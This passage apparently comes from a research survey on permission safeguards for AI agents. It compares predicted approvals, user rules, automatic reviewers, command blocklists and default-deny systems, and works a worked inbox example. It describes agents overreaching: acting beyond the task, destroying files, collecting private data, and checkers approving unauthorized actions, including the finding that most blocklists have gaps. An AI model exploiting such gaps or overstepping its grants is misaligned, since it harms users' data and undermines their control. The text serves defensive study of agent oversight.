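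The most closely related work, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes Janus, a system that turns a user's decision about one case into a broader rule for new cases. In tests with simulated users, a rule that suited the original case didn't always suit a later one.

### What the remedies cost

A safeguard can let through an action the user hasn't authorized (a *wrong grant*) or block one she has (a *wrong refusal*). It can also ask for approval so often that she stops reading the requests.

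Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to avoid interrupting users by predicting their answers to permission requests. Their program used a language model that saw the user's earlier decisions about sharing data, and it also drew on the decisions of similar users. The study of user-written rules compared three ways of supervising the same 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants either decided whether to approve every action, decided only on those that an automatic reviewer passed on to them, or wrote rules in advance. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, examined 1,709 lists of commands that coding agents must not run. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* tested automatic checkers that approve commands for users, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your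 Files* introduced a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

| Safeguard | Wrong grants | Wrong refusals | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting every answer | 15% of what users would refuse | 15% of what users would allow | None |
| Predicting only when confident | 5.6% of predictions wrong, both kinds together | Included in the previous column | 74% of requests |
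| User approves every action | 40% of actions beyond the task | 6% of required actions | 18 out of 18 actions |
| Automatic reviewer passes on doubtful actions | 46% | 3% | 10 out of 18 |
| User-written rules | 60% | Few | 10.9 out of 18 on average |
| Automatic checkers, original request | 54% to 93% | 10% to 37% | Not measured |
| Automatic checkers, limits stated | 8% to 26% | 2% to 3% | Not measured |
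| List of forbidden commands | 69% to 99% of lists have gaps | Not measured | None from the list itself |
| Default-deny, with changes held for review | Not measured | 99% of routine tasks succeeded | Fewer than with ordinary prompts |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because they come from different tasks and count errors differently. But they show that a safeguard can look good in one column because it does badly in another. For example, the confident predictions are accurate only because the program leaves three-quarters of the decisions to the user.

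Wu and colleagues' program also had an advantage over an observer of demonstrations, because it learned from refusals as well as approvals. Even so, without any of a user's earlier decisions, it was right 66.9% of the time. Always predicting "allow" would have been right 69% of the time, the share of approvals in the data. A few earlier decisions raised the program's accuracy to 77.7%, and the full history raised it to 85.1%. These figures exclude all cases in which a person wanted the program to ask again next time, which were probably harder to predict.

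One of its failures was a clear case of overgeneralization. A user happily shared data about travel, health and her home, but not about her finances, shopping or social life. The program was right about her only 49% of the time. Wu and colleagues suspect that it had carried over her permissiveness in some areas to the others, and her caution likewise. (The participant's sex isn't reported in this example; what matters is the split between areas.)

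People used rules written in advance mainly to postpone decisions, although such rules should avoid this guesswork. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 67%, compared with 40% for people who reviewed each action individually. It isn't clear why, and the groups may have differed from the start because some of the people writing rules joined the study later, without random assignment. The automatic reviewer referred all seven actions that went beyond the task to a person, so people made every wrong approval in that group.

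More informative approval prompts can help people reject unsafe requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved 55% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24% with the most informative one. Their approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 92% to 86%.

A list of forbidden commands is a form of default-allow, since it lets through whatever its author didn't think of. The list matches the text of a command, but its author cares about the command's effect, and many different commands can usually produce the same effect. Chen and Lin estimate that completing a list would take 217 more commands on average. Some of those commands also have everyday uses that the list's author had deliberately allowed, so a complete list would block more legitimate work.

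Default-deny avoids the need to foresee every dangerous command. In Sharma and Grossman's system, an agent can access only what the user has explicitly granted, and grants can be narrow. For example, a user can let the agent create calendar events in October but not change or delete any, so it couldn't delete a dentist appointment to make room for a meeting. Their case studies show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often users would grant too much or too little.

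The file system in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* starts with few permissions and lets the user add more as the agent works. It also keeps the original files intact until the user accepts the changes. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were still awaiting the user's review. Few people can currently make these choices. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that most relied either on frequent permission requests or on an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or control.

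### The inbox under three rules

Suppose the email assistant has seen its user archive 20 old newsletters and treats "archive old newsletters" as the permission she demonstrated. While she is away, it considers an action on each of 100 emails. Besides default-deny and default-allow, it could follow a third rule and take undemonstrated actions that it can undo, but ask before taking those it can't.

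| Possible action | Emails | Would she approve? | Default-deny | Default-allow | Ask if irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive old newsletters | 40 | Yes | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Archive recent newsletters | 20 | Yes | Refuses | Acts | Acts |
| Archive personal letters | 15 | No | Refuses | Acts | Acts |
| Permanently delete expired offers | 15 | Yes | Refuses | Acts | Asks |
| Permanently delete receipts | 10 | No | Refuses | Acts | Asks |

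Under default-deny, the assistant makes 35 wrong refusals and no wrong grants. If it asked instead of refusing, it would have to ask 60 questions. Under default-allow, it makes 25 wrong grants and destroys ten receipts. Under the third rule, it asks 25 questions and makes 15 wrong grants, all of which she can reverse.

If a wrong refusal or a wrongly archived letter adds 1 penalty point, a question 0.2 and a lost receipt 20, default-deny totals 35 points and default-allow 215. The third rule totals 20 if she answers every question correctly. But if she approves 40% of the deletions she doesn't want, as people did when every action needed their approval, she loses four receipts and the total rises to 100. With these penalties, the third rule beats default-deny only if she approves fewer than 7.5% of the deletions she doesn't want.

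The assistant could avoid the questions by moving deleted emails to a folder that keeps them for 30 days. Every action in the table would then be reversible if she looked in the folder in time. An archived letter from the tax office is also easy to restore, but that only helps before the deadline in the letter has passed. Of the file damage reports with known effects, 40% involved losses that nobody could fully repair. Some users didn't notice the damage until later.

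Reading is harder to classify. An assistant that searches a manager's mailbox changes nothing there, so a rule about deletions and edits would allow the search. But nobody can undo what the assistant has learned or passed on. Unnecessary data collection was the most common violation in Cao and colleagues' tests, so the third rule has to treat access to private information as irreversible, and the assistant will have to ask more questions.

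Reversibility also can't replace authorization. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners care both whether they can undo an action and whether it matches what they wanted. When the limits were stated, the checker for OpenAI's Codex rated 30 actions as having little authorization and medium risk, yet it approved 16 of them. In 15 of those 16 cases, it described the action as reversible, limited or small. The third rule is meant for when the user's wishes are unknown. If she has said her letters must stay in the inbox, the assistant shouldn't archive them just because she could move them back.

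If she hasn't said so, and she moves one back, the assistant gets a negative example that default-deny would never have produced.
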